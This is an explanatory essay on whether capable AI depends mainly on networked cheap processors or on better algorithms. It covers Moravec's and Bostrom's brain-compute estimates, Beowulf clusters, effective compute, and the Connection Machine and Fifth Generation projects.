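# Networked processors or better algorithms: two routes to capable AI

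## What are the two routes, and what is in dispute?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that tries to make machines do what people use their minds for, such as reading text, recognizing a face or winning at chess. Every such machine needs hardware to do the calculating and a program to determine what the hardware calculates. Since the 1970s, researchers have disagreed about whether the field lacked sufficient hardware or the right programs. Some held that machine intelligence would become achievable once engineers could connect enough cheap processors. Others answered that nobody yet knew what program to run on them.

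An early exchange took place at Stanford University in May 1976. Hans Moravec, then a graduate student, had written *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976), which had one section on connecting processors and another on programming them once connected. John McCarthy, who had given AI its name in the 1950s and ran the Stanford laboratory, replied the same month. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), he doubted that AI's existing ideas would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power, a thousand times more than Moravec thought necessary. He also believed that the computers of 1976 could already reach that level if programmed well enough.

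These are separate objections, but people have conflated them with several other claims ever since. Distinguishing the claims requires a few terms.

### Processors, programs and training

A processor is a chip that carries out instructions. A program is a list of such instructions, and an algorithm is the method the program follows. An algorithm doesn't depend on the machine, so long division is the same algorithm whether a child or a chip does it. Work is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Each is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition or multiplication, on numbers with a fractional part. FLOP/s is the number of these operations a machine does per second. Older writing on supercomputers uses "megaflops" for a million FLOP/s and "gigaflops" for a billion. Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training or running an AI system, usually counted in FLOP.

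Many AI programs of the 1970s consisted of rules that people wrote by hand. Today's leading systems are neural networks, which turn an input into an output through long chains of multiplications and additions. What a network does depends on the numbers it multiplies by, called its parameters. Large networks have billions of parameters, far too many for anyone to choose, so a computer finds them through training. It repeatedly runs the network on examples, measures how far the predictions miss, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces this error, called the loss. For a network that predicts text, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the word that came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of about 0.69, and a probability of one tenth gives about 2.3.

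Neural networks have changed what "the program" means in the dispute. For McCarthy in 1976, it was mostly something a person would have to think up. With a neural network, people write the training procedure and the layout of the network, and the processors compute the rest from data. Progress on the program now usually means algorithmic progress, a change in methods, and often in the data, that lets a system reach the same performance with less compute.

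### Cheap processors: the Beowulf project

Until the 1990s, a scientist who needed a lot of calculation had to get time on a supercomputer, a custom-designed machine with very few buyers. The first Cray-2 machines, released in 1985, cost $12 million to $17 million (Bader, 2026, *Linux and High-Performance Computing*). The Cray-2 was a vector computer, whose processors apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers at once.

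NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center wanted a more modest machine, a workstation for a single scientist that would run at one gigaflops and cost less than $50,000. According to Merkey's *Beowulf History*, Donald Becker and Thomas Sterling began to sketch a design in late 1993, and the project, named Beowulf, started early the next year. They connected ordinary personal computers with Ethernet, the standard office network, and ran the free operating system Linux on each. The result was a commodity cluster. A cluster is many separate computers networked to work on one job, and a commodity processor is a chip made for the mass market rather than for supercomputers.

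Cohen (1999), in *Computing with Beowulf*, reported for NASA that the first Beowulf, in 1994, had 16 Intel 486 processors and ran real applications at 50 megaflops, a twentieth of the target. Bell and Gray (2001), in *High Performance Computing*, say that this machine met the target, but Cohen gives the measured speed and is probably more reliable. Two clusters with newer Pentium Pro chips and a faster Ethernet reached the target in 1996, again with 16 processors each and for about $50,000. Much of that twentyfold gain in two years came from parts that other firms had developed for other customers.

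This is also why clusters were cheaper than custom supercomputers. According to *Beowulf*, by the project's own team, Ridge, Becker and colleagues, the market for personal computers was about a hundred times the size of the market for scientific workstations, and that volume let prices fall while the chips got faster. A supercomputer firm had to recover its development costs from a few buyers. Bell and Gray report that vendors of proprietary systems charged up to $30,000 per microprocessor when a commodity one installed in a cluster cost about $3,000. By their count, vector machines on the TOP500, a list of the world's fastest computers, fell from 332 in 1993 to 50 in 2001, while machines built from ordinary microprocessors rose from 133 to 450. Only 28 machines on the 2001 list were Beowulfs, and vendors such as IBM sold most of the others. Bader, who built a rival Linux cluster with a faster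 and more expensive network, argues that his design was the real template for what followed. By 2017, every system on the list ran Linux.

The cheap processors were a bargain only for some programs, though. Data moves between the computers in a cluster 10 to 1,000 times more slowly than within one of them. Bell and Gray put the typical cluster's speed on real work at 5 to 15 percent of its advertised peak, compared with 30 to 50 percent for machines whose processors share a memory. Cohen describes a job that suited a cluster because the processors didn't have to exchange data. Michael Gross, a physicist at Goddard, tested 96 models of the universe by running each on its own processor in a 128-processor Beowulf that had cost $210,000. The work took a little over a day, instead of the three months it would have taken on his old workstation. Car-crash simulations, in which every part of the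 problem affects the others, stayed on vector machines.

Nobody at Goddard was trying to build an artificial mind, but their work mattered to the argument about AI because of the price. A single laboratory could now afford a hundred processors and add more as money came in.

### Four claims that are easy to confuse

The strongest form of the hardware position, the sufficiency claim, is that enough processors will by themselves yield capable machines. In *Intelligence as an Emergent Behavior or, The Songs of Eden* (1988), Daniel Hillis described the idea that a large enough network of artificial neurons would, at some critical mass, "spontaneously begin to think". Hillis had designed the Connection Machine, a computer with up to 65,536 small processors, and he saw the appeal of building intelligence without first understanding it. But he judged the idea unproductive as a way to build anything,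 because it offers no guidance on how to construct the network and no insight into why it would work.

"The arrival of intelligent machines is paced by the growth of computing power," Moravec (1998) wrote in *Power and Presence*. According to this pacing claim, available hardware sets the speed of AI progress because workable programs follow once the hardware exists, though people still have to write them. Moravec attributes computers' victory over the world chess champion partly to a handful of good ideas, picked out by trial and error from a larger number of bad ones. But he thinks a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences the machines could explore mattered most. He bases his wider case on a comparison of computers with the brain and on the record of AI programs, which, according to his article *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), tended to improve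 as fast as researchers got access to faster machines.

So neither of these well-known hardware advocates believed that processors alone would produce capable AI, and refuting the sufficiency claim does not refute Moravec. One enormous computer that does nothing clever would refute the sufficiency claim, but a defender of the pacing claim could always reply that the programmers need a few more years. I would count that as a weakness too, because no delay counts against the pacing claim unless someone says in advance how long the programs may take.

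On the other side, the boldest claim is McCarthy's second objection, that existing machines were already fast enough. He repeated it in *What is artificial intelligence?*, a later set of questions and answers, giving his opinion that the computers of 30 years earlier would have sufficed "if only we knew how to program them". This situation, in which the hardware for a capability exists and only the program is missing, is now called hardware overhang. Moravec (2000), in *Ripples and Puddles*, allowed that the idea that existing machines are fast enough can seem plausible for reasoning, but called it "preposterous for sensing", because eyes and ears take in megabytes of raw data every second, enough to overwhelm any computer built up to then.

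A more modest claim is that algorithms contribute more to progress than hardware does. Someone can think that the computers of 1976 were hopelessly slow and still attribute most of the progress since then to better algorithms.

McCarthy's claim about old machines and Moravec's claim about pace could both be true. Researchers find programs largely by trying things out, and every trial uses compute, so it may take a large computer to find a program that would run on a small one. McCarthy would then be right about what the old machines could have run, and Moravec about when anyone would find the program. Bostrom (1998) drew a similar distinction in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, estimating when hardware would match the brain and separately discussing how to create the software.

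### Effective compute

Both camps can use the same bookkeeping. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithm, relative to a reference algorithm:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

Suppose 100 processors, each doing 10¹³ FLOP/s, train a neural network for 10⁵ seconds, a little over a day. Together they do 10²⁰ FLOP. If they use the reference algorithm, its efficiency is 1 by definition, so effective compute is also 10²⁰. With 200 processors and the same algorithm, total FLOP and effective compute both double. If instead someone finds an algorithm that reaches the same loss with half the work, its efficiency is 2, and the original 100 processors running for the same time also give an effective compute of 2 × 10²⁰. Doubling the processors therefore has the same effect as halving the work if the job divides evenly among the processors,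 which it seldom quite does on real networks.

Gains in efficiency can be far larger than twofold. In *Pentium Pro inside*, Warren, Becker and colleagues (1997) simulated gravity on a supercomputer with thousands of Pentium Pro chips. The obvious algorithm calculates the pull between every pair of particles, so its work grows with the square of their number. A treecode treats each group of distant particles as a single body, so its work grows only a little faster than the number of particles. On 6,800 processors, the treecode ran at 430 gigaflops and the obvious algorithm at 635, but the treecode was about 100,000 times more efficient for a simulation of 322 million particles. Matching it with the obvious algorithm would have taken hundreds of millions of processors.

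The factor of 100,000 applies only to a problem of that size. By the same scaling rule, the advantage would almost disappear at a thousand particles, and only someone with a very large machine could attempt 322 million. The efficiency term in the formula can therefore depend on the physical compute it multiplies, so this result does not show that algorithms win.

Even where the two terms are independent, the formula treats them alike and doesn't show how much each has grown. If physical compute rises eightfold over some period and efficiency twofold, effective compute rises sixteenfold, and three of the four doublings came from hardware. If the two growth figures were reversed, the total would be the same, but three of the doublings would have come from algorithms. Only measurement can settle which happened, and even a measured share doesn't establish what caused the growth. If researchers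 found the better algorithm by running thousands of experiments, some of the credit that the formula assigns to algorithms belongs to the processors that ran them. If investors paid for the extra processors only because a new algorithm could use them, some of the credit assigned to hardware belongs to the algorithm.

The efficiency term is undefined when the reference algorithm never reaches the performance in question, however long it runs, because no multiple of physical compute is then equivalent to the new method. This was McCarthy's first worry in 1976. He thought a billion times the power might not be enough with the wrong ideas.

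## Why did anyone think networked processors could match a brain?

The human brain proves that some amount of hardware is enough for intelligence. In 1976 Moravec set out to estimate how much. He argued that engineers ought to be able to build intelligent machines, since blind trial and error had produced clever animals along several separate evolutionary lines. Octopuses are mollusks, and their ancestors split from ours when animals had only a primitive net of nerves. Yet he described a film in which an octopus works out how to pull the cork from a fishbowl and then eats the lobster inside. Crows and ravens, which often outwit people, rely on brain areas that mammals don't have.

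He also thought that the cleverest animals all had about a hundred billion neurons, or nerve cells. A bee has about a million. But the number of neurons can't fully explain intelligence, because whales have larger brains than people. Two decades later, Bostrom conceded that a large cortex is apparently not enough for human intelligence. He suspected that some fairly simple difference was responsible, perhaps an inborn drive to learn about abstract relationships, which would mean that whales have the hardware but lack a small part of the program.

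### A millionfold gap

Moravec compared the human nervous system with the PDP-10, the mainframe on which AI laboratories did most of their work in the 1970s. In one comparison, based on vision, he treated the optic nerve's signal as a picture of a million points, because the nerve has about a million fibers. He took the visual cortex to be a thousand times as thick as the layer of neurons that performs one simple operation, such as sharpening an edge, and the eye to handle ten pictures a second. That gives 10⁶ × 10³ × 10, or 10¹⁰ point-operations per second. A carefully hand-coded program on the PDP-10 needed 160 seconds to apply one such operation to a million points, which is about 6,000 points per second, so the computer was 1.6 million times too slow. He cut this factor to roughly 100,000 for the visual system alone, since a computer need not apply every operation to every part of every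 picture.

His other comparison came from information theory. He defined the compute power of a system as the information in its next change of state, divided by the time the change takes:

CP = Σ (−pᵢ log₂ pᵢ) / tᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability that the system moves to state i, and tᵢ is the time this takes. A perfectly predictable system scores zero, and one that can reach any of N equally likely states in t seconds scores log₂N / t bits per second. In a microsecond, the PDP-10 could carry out one of 2⁵ instructions on one of 2⁴ registers and one of 2¹⁸ memory locations, which makes 27 bits per microsecond, or 27 million bits per second. Many sequences of instructions have the same result, which reduces the figure to 8.5 million. He assumed that the brain has 40 billion neurons, each of which either fires or doesn't and can change once a millisecond. That gives 40 × 10¹² bits per second,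 about a million times the computer's maximum.

The agreement between the two methods is less impressive than it looks. The information measure rises with unpredictability, so a large enough box of random-noise generators would score higher than any computer while calculating nothing useful. Comparing vision programs with visual tissue is sounder because both do roughly the same job, and Moravec developed this method further in later work.

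### What a million computers would cost

Moravec expected falling prices to close the gap. Electronic parts had been getting ten times cheaper every five years, counting gains in speed and reliability, and occasionally a hundred times cheaper when a new mass market opened, as it did with transistor radios in the early 1960s. He thought washing machines, televisions and cars would soon create a mass market for small processors, so he forecast a hundredfold drop in price over the next five years and a tenfold drop over the five after that.

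He based his estimate on the LSI-11, a small 16-bit computer that sold in quantity for under $500. With another $500 of memory, it was somewhat less powerful than a PDP-10. He estimated that a million of these machines would equal a brain. In 1976 a million dollars bought a thousand of them. He wrote that in ten years the same money should buy the computing power of a million, in fewer but faster processors.

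In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec recalled imagining an Apollo-scale project to connect a million single-chip computers within about ten years for a few billion dollars. Even this, his most ambitious hardware plan, depended on algorithms that researchers would develop on the machine as it grew.

Moravec's later data show that his price forecast was far too optimistic. The table of machines in his 1998 essay lists a 1986 personal computer that cost $500 and ran at 0.53 MIPS (million instructions per second). A million dollars would have bought 2,000 of them, with a combined speed of about 1,070 MIPS. The table puts a PDP-10 at 0.66 MIPS, so the money would have bought the power of about 1,600 PDP-10s, several hundred times less than he had predicted. The most computing power per dollar in the table rose about 120-fold between 1976 and 1986, instead of a thousandfold. None of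 the table's machines from the mid-1970s comes close to the value for money he saw in the LSI-11.

### A network made of sorting circuits

Separate computers must exchange data to work together on one problem. Moravec rejected a single memory shared by all of them because it would need up to a million connections and cost much more than the processors. Instead, he wanted each computer to have its own memory and be able to send messages to any other at any time, without a wire between every pair.

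He found the means in a 1968 paper by K. E. Batcher on sorting networks. The basic part is a circuit that takes two numbers and sends the smaller to one wire and the larger to another. Layers of these circuits merge two sorted lists into one, and a series of increasingly large merges sorts any list of a fixed length.

A system can deliver messages by sorting them. All the computers send at the same instant, and each message carries its destination's number, its sender's number and a priority. One sorting network groups the messages by destination, with the most urgent first in each group. The system then merges in a blank message for every destination, so that each group starts with a blank followed by the most urgent real message. A row of circuits swaps the contents of those two, and another sorting network puts everything back in order of sender. If computers 3 and 7 both send to computer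 5 and the message from 3 is more urgent, computer 5 receives that message. Computer 3 gets a blank, which confirms delivery, and computer 7 gets its own message back and has to try again.

The hardware this network needs per processor grows as the square of log N, where N is the number of processors and log N is roughly the number of times one can halve N before reaching 1. Going from about a thousand processors to about a million raises log N from 10 to 20, so the hardware per processor should rise fourfold. Moravec's count of chip packages rose slightly less, from about four per computer for 1,024 computers to about 13 for a million. With a direct wire between every pair of computers, the same increase would have required about a thousand times as many links per computer.

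Moravec calculated that a message between any two of 1,024 computers would take 200 bit times to deliver, where a bit time is the time one bit takes to pass a given point. The circuits accounted for 110 of these, the length of the message for 70, and a delay at the swapping stage for the other 20. At 100 million bits per second, a message would arrive in two microseconds, and at 200 million, in one. A PDP-10 carried out one or two instructions in that time, so getting a number from another computer would have taken little longer than reading it from its own memory. The office networks that later linked Beowulf clusters were much slower relative to their processors. But Moravec's network was a design on paper, and its speed depended on careful engineering with the fastest circuits of the day.

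He also sketched how to program the machine, using a variant of Lisp, the language of much AI research at the time. A Lisp program consists largely of functions inside other functions. A processor evaluating F(a, b, c) would hand a, b and c to three free processors, wait for their answers, and pass the body of F to another. A function that calls itself several times, as in a search through possible chess moves, would soon spread over the whole machine. To stop the tasks from interfering with one another, he removed the commands that change stored data in place. He admitted that his software plans were "only partly baked". They described how to divide an existing program among the processors, but did not include a program for recognizing a face or understanding a sentence.

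### "With enough power anything will fly"

Moravec addressed that gap with an analogy to flight. Birds, bats and insects had shown that flight was possible long before people achieved it. Flight was "heartbreakingly difficult" for machines with too little power for their weight, such as Samuel Langley's steam-powered aircraft. With enough power, he concluded, "anything will fly", even a shingle. Engineers then learned the finer points of aerodynamics from crude airplanes that already flew.

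For AI, this meant that researchers were wasting effort looking for efficient methods that might not exist. He wrote that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were already known, but that machines were too slow to run them. Faster machines would let researchers compare rival methods by experiment. They would also do some of the programming, so that clumsy early systems could help improve themselves.

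The whole argument depends on the claim about brute-force solutions. Faster hardware directly makes AI more capable when someone already knows a method that would work if it ran a million times faster. Otherwise, it only produces the wrong answer sooner, although it may still speed up the search for a better method. McCarthy, who was Moravec's adviser, thought that AI mostly lacked such methods. According to Moravec, McCarthy joked that the field needed two Newtons and three Einsteins.

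### From the retina to the brain

Moravec's estimate of the target rose over time, from about 10¹² operations per second in the 1970s to 10¹³ in the mid-1980s and 10¹⁴ in the 1990s. Moravec's essay of 1998 derives the last figure from the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. The retina was a convenient sample because biologists understood it fairly well and because robot vision programs did similar work. The calculation has only a few steps:

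- The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second, which makes 10 million detections per second.
- A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection. Matching the retina therefore takes a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.
- The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimeters, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. Multiplying 1,000 MIPS by 100,000 gives 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

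He checked the result against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer needed about 16,000 instructions per position, so Deep Blue was equivalent to about 3 million MIPS at chess, a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, which would make the two figures agree. But nobody had measured that fraction, and if Kasparov had used a thousandth, the same calculation would make the brain more than thirty times as powerful as estimated.

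The final hardware figure also assumes that good algorithms exist. Dividing 10¹⁴ instructions per second among 100 billion neurons gives 1,000 per neuron. Moravec acknowledged that this is probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can produce 1,000 precisely timed pulses in a second. His estimate was for very efficient programs that reproduce what a group of a thousand neurons does together. Vision researchers had such programs for the retina, but nobody had them for the rest of the brain.

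Some supercomputers of 1998 could do a few million MIPS, but they cost tens of millions of dollars, and Moravec doubted that anyone would use one to imitate a single person. He asked instead when 100 million MIPS would cost about $1,000. The best value for 1997 in his table was 119 MIPS per $1,000, about 20 doublings short. Those doublings would take until 2017 at one a year, the pace he saw in the late 1990s, or until about 2027 at one every 18 months, the pace of the 1980s, and he settled on the 2020s.

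### Bostrom's range

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar forecast in 1997 and revised it the next year. Bostrom took Moravec's 10¹⁴ operations per second as his lower figure and got an upper one by counting signals between neurons:

10¹¹ neurons × 5,000 synapses each × 100 signals per second × 5 bits per signal ≈ 10¹⁷

A synapse is a junction where one neuron passes signals to another. The product is actually 2.5 × 10¹⁷, but a factor of two doesn't affect the argument. The higher of the two figures applies if a computer has to simulate every neuron, and the lower one if it can replace a thousand neurons with something simpler that has the same effect.

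The fastest supercomputer in December 1997 did 1.5 × 10¹² operations per second. Bostrom assumed that speeds would double every 12 to 18 months, so he expected supercomputers to pass the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the upper one between 2015 and 2024. AI researchers might have to wait up to another decade for machines that fast.

He thought that because the brain works in parallel, it would be enough to make a great number of "moderately fast processors" and connect them, either in one box or as a cluster over a fast local network. He expected brain simulations to be fairly easy to divide among computers, and even thought that volunteers' machines on the internet might one day run them. That seems optimistic, given that his own arithmetic assumes 5,000 synapses per neuron. Unless most of those connections stayed within one computer, the simulation would generate the kind of traffic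 between computers that slows clusters down.

Bostrom looked to neuroscience for the software. He thought a machine with the right learning rules and initial wiring could learn as a child does, through cameras, microphones and robot limbs. The brain, he thought, might use as few as two or three such rules. He doubted that backpropagation, the usual procedure for working out how to adjust each parameter of an artificial neural network, would be adequate, because it seemed to scale badly beyond a few thousand neurons.

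Bostrom was more hopeful about the wiring, because the cortex seems to be adaptable. When experimenters rerouted visual signals to the hearing area of newborn ferrets, that area became sensitive to visual features. In people blind since early childhood, the visual area can help with reading Braille by touch. If the cortex begins as general-purpose tissue, researchers would have relatively little inborn detail to copy. Bostrom estimated that neuroscience would know enough in about fifteen years, or by 2012, which he called "a wild guess". Unlike his hardware dates, this estimate for the software did not extend a trend measured over decades.

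### Is the retina a fair sample?

The journal that published Moravec's essay also published an exchange between him and his readers, *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), by Hanson and others. Anders Sandberg, who later wrote with Bostrom about brain simulation, raised the most detailed objections to the brain estimate.

Sandberg worried mainly that the retina may not represent the rest of the brain. It is highly optimized, regular and almost flat, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that could do far more computing. Moravec agreed that the retina was untypical and said he would have used another structure if he had known of a convincing computer equivalent. He added that an estimate based on the retina could be too high or too low. The retina may have evolved to do more computation than average tissue, because vision is so important and the retina has to be thin.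 Or better designs may have evolved elsewhere in the brain, because the tissue there doesn't have to be transparent.

Sandberg also objected to scaling by volume because, by his count, the brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina. He concluded that Moravec's figure might be too small, but scaling by neuron count would lower it to 1 million to 10 million MIPS. Moravec defended volume by arguing that evolution can make one large neuron as easily as two small ones, and that a neuron with many more synapses may do the work of many small ones. In the 1980s, Moravec had himself scaled by neuron count to reach his figure of 10¹³.

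Sandberg then made a separate estimate from the structure of the cortex. He divided it into about 10⁸ columns of roughly 100 neurons each and assumed that each column connects to 1 percent of the others, which gives 10¹⁴ links. At 100 signals per second and one instruction per signal, the total is 10¹⁶ instructions per second, or 10¹⁰ MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's figure. Moravec didn't accept that counting signals measures computation. "It is the final computation that matters, not the fuss in doing it," he wrote. This is a fair reply if someone can find a way to produce the same result with fewer operations. Until then, the larger number is the safer guide to what a builder would need.

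Sandberg pointed out that a MIPS rating depends heavily on the benchmark and the processor's design, and may be of little use for comparing systems as different as a computer and a brain. Moravec answered that his benchmarks usually agreed to within a factor of two, which addresses comparisons between computers but not between computers and brains. Sandberg ended by asking, "How much do algorithms matter?" Moravec gave no number, but he said that more specialized methods seemed much better for robots than neural networks, which he associated with the brain's slow components.

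Nobody knew the right number, but these disagreements had a fairly small effect on when the hardware was expected to arrive. A hundredfold error in the estimate is fewer than seven doublings of computing power, so it moves the date by seven to ten years.

### When the hardware arrived

In an October 2005 postscript, Bostrom wrote that IBM's Blue Gene/L, which got its speed from many processors working in parallel, had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. This passed the lower figure within the years he had given. He added that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI seemed to have occurred.

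If 10¹⁴ is the right figure, a machine with a brain's worth of power existed and showed no general intelligence, which counts against the sufficiency claim. This is only weak evidence against the pacing claim, because AI researchers did not have the machine to themselves and nobody had the efficient programs that the lower figure assumes. If the upper figure is right, the hardware was still almost 400 times too slow. The postscript raised the possible upper estimate further. The Blue Brain project planned to simulate 10,000 neurons in fine biological detail, and Bostrom estimated that simulating a whole brain at that level would take about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second. A range that wide makes the hardware forecast very hard to refute. In 2008, Bostrom put the chance at less than 50 percent that superintelligence, meaning an AI much smarter than the best human minds in nearly every field,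 would exist by 2033.

Hardware also reached the upper figure on schedule. Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) reports that by 2020 the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku could do about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, and a single V100 graphics chip, which cost roughly $10,000, could do about 10¹⁴. If we treat a FLOP as roughly equal to an instruction, Moravec's price forecast was within a factor of ten at the start of the decade he had named. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match the brain, given the right software. He put less weight on estimates from the retina, partly because, as Sandberg had objected, the retina differs from the rest of the brain. Newer work has not settled the number. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) adopts Carlsmith's figure, while *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) reports a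 range of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

All these figures are for the computation needed to run a brain-like program, and finding the program by training can take far more. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, a neural network that uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to label one picture. Training it took about 10¹⁹ FLOP, a billion times as much. Moravec anticipated part of this in 1998, when he expected factories to train robot programs on supercomputers perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the computer in each robot, and then copy the results.

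## Why did the early parallel machines not become intelligent?

In the 1980s, two large projects tried to build AI on many processors. An American start-up, Thinking Machines Corporation, sold Hillis's Connection Machine, and the Japanese government paid for the Fifth Generation project. Both produced working parallel computers, but neither produced anything close to general intelligence. Critics and defenders of the hardware position explain this very differently, and some of their explanations fit the machines much better than others.

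### The Connection Machine

Hillis planned the machine as a doctoral student at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. One program he had in mind was the semantic network, which stores knowledge as concepts, such as "canary" and "bird", joined by links such as "is a kind of". An ordinary computer follows these links one after another. A machine with a small processor for each concept could follow thousands at once.

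MIT students interviewed the company's engineers in 1997 for a course paper, *Final Report*. The first model, the CM-1 of 1986, had up to 65,536 processors, each handling one bit at a time with 4,096 bits of memory. A host computer sent the same instruction to all of them, and each processor either carried it out on its own data or skipped that step. Adding two 32-bit numbers took at least 32 steps, but the machine could add 65,536 pairs in the same time. Its top speed was 1,000 MIPS.

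The Computer History Museum's *The Connection Machine* describes the wiring as a 12-dimensional hypercube. The machine had 4,096 chips with 16 processors each, so each chip could have its own 12-digit binary number. Wires connected each chip to the 12 others whose numbers differed from its own in exactly one digit. A message got one digit closer to its destination at every step, so it needed at most 12 steps.

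Researchers tried the CM-1 on stereo vision, object recognition and document search, and soon ran out of memory. Each processor had only 4,096 bits of memory, enough for about 500 letters of text, so a larger concept did not fit. A Cornell professor who tested text retrieval on the machine reported "horrible" results. Data also had to go in and out through the host computer, which was slow.

The CM-1's 65,536 processors had no floating-point hardware because the designers expected AI programs to manipulate symbols and do little arithmetic. But Craig Stanfill, one of the company's engineers, found that floating-point processors helped with memory-based reasoning, in which a program handles a new case by calculating which stored cases are most like it. The designers were therefore at least partly wrong about which algorithms AI would need.

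Thinking Machines' CM-2 of 1987 added as many as 2,048 floating-point units and reached 2,500 MIPS. It also ran Fortran, the language of scientific computing, and sold mainly to scientists and oil companies. By 1989 the company no longer mentioned AI when describing itself. The CM-5 of 1991 used standard microprocessors, and in June 1993 the four fastest computers on the first TOP500 list were CM-5s. The company broke up in bankruptcy in 1994.

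The turn away from AI was partly financial. *Fortune* magazine had predicted a $500 billion market for intelligent computing by 1993, but that market never appeared, and the university laboratories that wanted the machines got them at a steep discount. Hillis also changed his mind about the problem. He had hoped the machine would retrieve common-sense knowledge, but he later admitted he had been "personally naive about how difficult common sense reasoning was".

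### Forty MIPS from 4,096 processors

Moravec spent a sabbatical at Thinking Machines in 1992 and tried to run one of his robot programs on a CM-2 with 4,096 processors, the size that a handful of AI laboratories had received. The program combined evidence from a robot's sensors into a map of its surroundings. The evidence and the map were separate grids, and the program had to keep aligning them in different ways. Each time, the processors had to wait for data from one another. Moravec tried about half a dozen arrangements and never got more than about 40 MIPS.

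His workstation ran at 20 MIPS, so two of them would have done the same job, at about 40 MIPS, for less money and trouble. His parallel machine had 4,096 processors, a sixteenth of a full CM-2, and a sixteenth of the CM-2's advertised top speed is about 156 MIPS. By this rough estimate, he lost three quarters of the machine's power.

This was only one program, and the CM-2 was very good at physical simulations that matched its grid. But Moravec wrote that other users had the same experience and that AI laboratories used their CM-2s very little. The CM-5 had a more flexible network and would have suited him better, but the smallest one cost a few million dollars, more than any AI project he knew of could afford. Instead, he sometimes ran learning programs on a few dozen office workstations over the holidays. He couldn't control a robot that way, because colleagues complained when their computers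 slowed down.

### The Fifth Generation project

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry started the Fifth Generation project in 1982 as a planned ten-year effort. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the investment at ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, and the staff at around 100 young engineers. They worked at a new institute, ICOT, and most were on loan from Japanese computer manufacturers. ICOT's *Overview of The Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project* describes the aim as a new kind of computer that would process knowledge by logical inference, with many processors working in parallel.

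ICOT chose logic programming, in which a program consists of facts and rules. One rule might be that X is a grandparent of Z if X is a parent of Y and Y is a parent of Z. If a user asks who Ann's grandparents are, the computer matches the question to this rule by setting Z to Ann. That match is one logical inference. It leaves two simpler questions, who Ann's parents are and who their parents are, which the computer answers in the same way. The project measured speed in logical inferences per second (LIPS), which the University of Washington's *Logical Inferences Per Second* defines as the number of successful matches a system makes each second.

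A computer can earn a very high score in LIPS (logical inferences per second) just by copying lists, because LIPS counts inferences regardless of what they achieve. ICOT's *What is PIM?* gives the speed of its parallel inference machines on "append", a tiny program that joins two lists by moving one item per inference. One processor did 300,000 to 600,000 inferences a second. For the largest machine, with 512 processors, ICOT gave a figure of about 250 million, which it equated to 3,600 MIPS.

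AIST's *Outline of 5 modules of PIM* lists five models of the machine: one with up to 512 processors, two with up to 256 and two with 16. The larger ones used three kinds of network. As parallel computers, they did what ICOT had promised. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, found that the project had met its target of 100 million logical inferences per second. In several cases, doubling the processors almost halved the running time. ICOT also built systems for legal reasoning, theorem proving and biological databases.

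The hopes for AI had shrunk long before. In August 1984, *Japan's Fifth Generation Project* (Laws, 1984) summarized a newspaper report that the project had drastically cut its budget for vision, speech understanding and translation. Five years later, computer specialists told the Los Angeles Times (1989) that the project had veered from AI into parallel processing and logic programming.

Edward Feigenbaum, an American pioneer of expert systems, had warned in a 1983 book that the United States would fall behind without a similar effort. Ten years later, he and a colleague reviewed the results in *The Japanese National Fifth Generation Project* (Feigenbaum and Shrobe, 1993). They praised the programming system, and measured speeds had reached 150 million LIPS, but ICOT had built its applications only as demonstrations. According to Feigenbaum and Shrobe, the manufacturers became disenchanted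 because customers had nothing useful to run and the language was outside the mainstream. Tech Monitor reported that most of the manufacturers had built one-off prototypes and never put them into production. In June 1992 the Japanese government offered the software free to anyone, according to a *New York Times* story reprinted in Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*.

Even friendly evaluators doubted that ICOT had needed its own hardware. Clark (1992), in *FGCS Project Evaluation Report*, expected the software to be the lasting legacy and asked whether ICOT had needed to build five machines. Bibel wondered whether general-purpose parallel computers would have worked just as well.

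### Was AI starved of computing power?

Moravec argued that AI progressed slowly in these decades because researchers had hardly any computing power. By his account, computers in general became a hundred thousand times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, while the power available to an AI program stayed near 1 MIPS. AI laboratories bought cheaper machines instead of faster ones because funding had fallen after the 1960s, more groups shared it, and researchers liked having computers to themselves. In the 1960s they paid a few million dollars for a good fraction of a MIPS. They could get 1 MIPS from a $100,000 Vax by the early 1980s, about the same from a $10,000 Sun-3 workstation by the middle of the decade, and from a $1,000 basic personal computer in 1990.

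After 1990 there was no longer a reason to buy cheaper machines, so the power available to each program began to double every year and reached 500 MIPS by 1998. Meanwhile, programs learned to read print, recognize speech and drive across the country. Moravec took this as evidence that the old ideas were sound and had only lacked hardware. He put a smaller part of the blame on McCarthy and others, who had taught generations of students that they didn't need faster machines.

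The line was not quite as flat as he suggested. His own table lists the PDP-1 of 1960 at 0.12 MIPS and the Sun-3 of 1986 at 2.05, a 17-fold increase. That is still far less than a hundred-thousandfold increase, so his main point holds.

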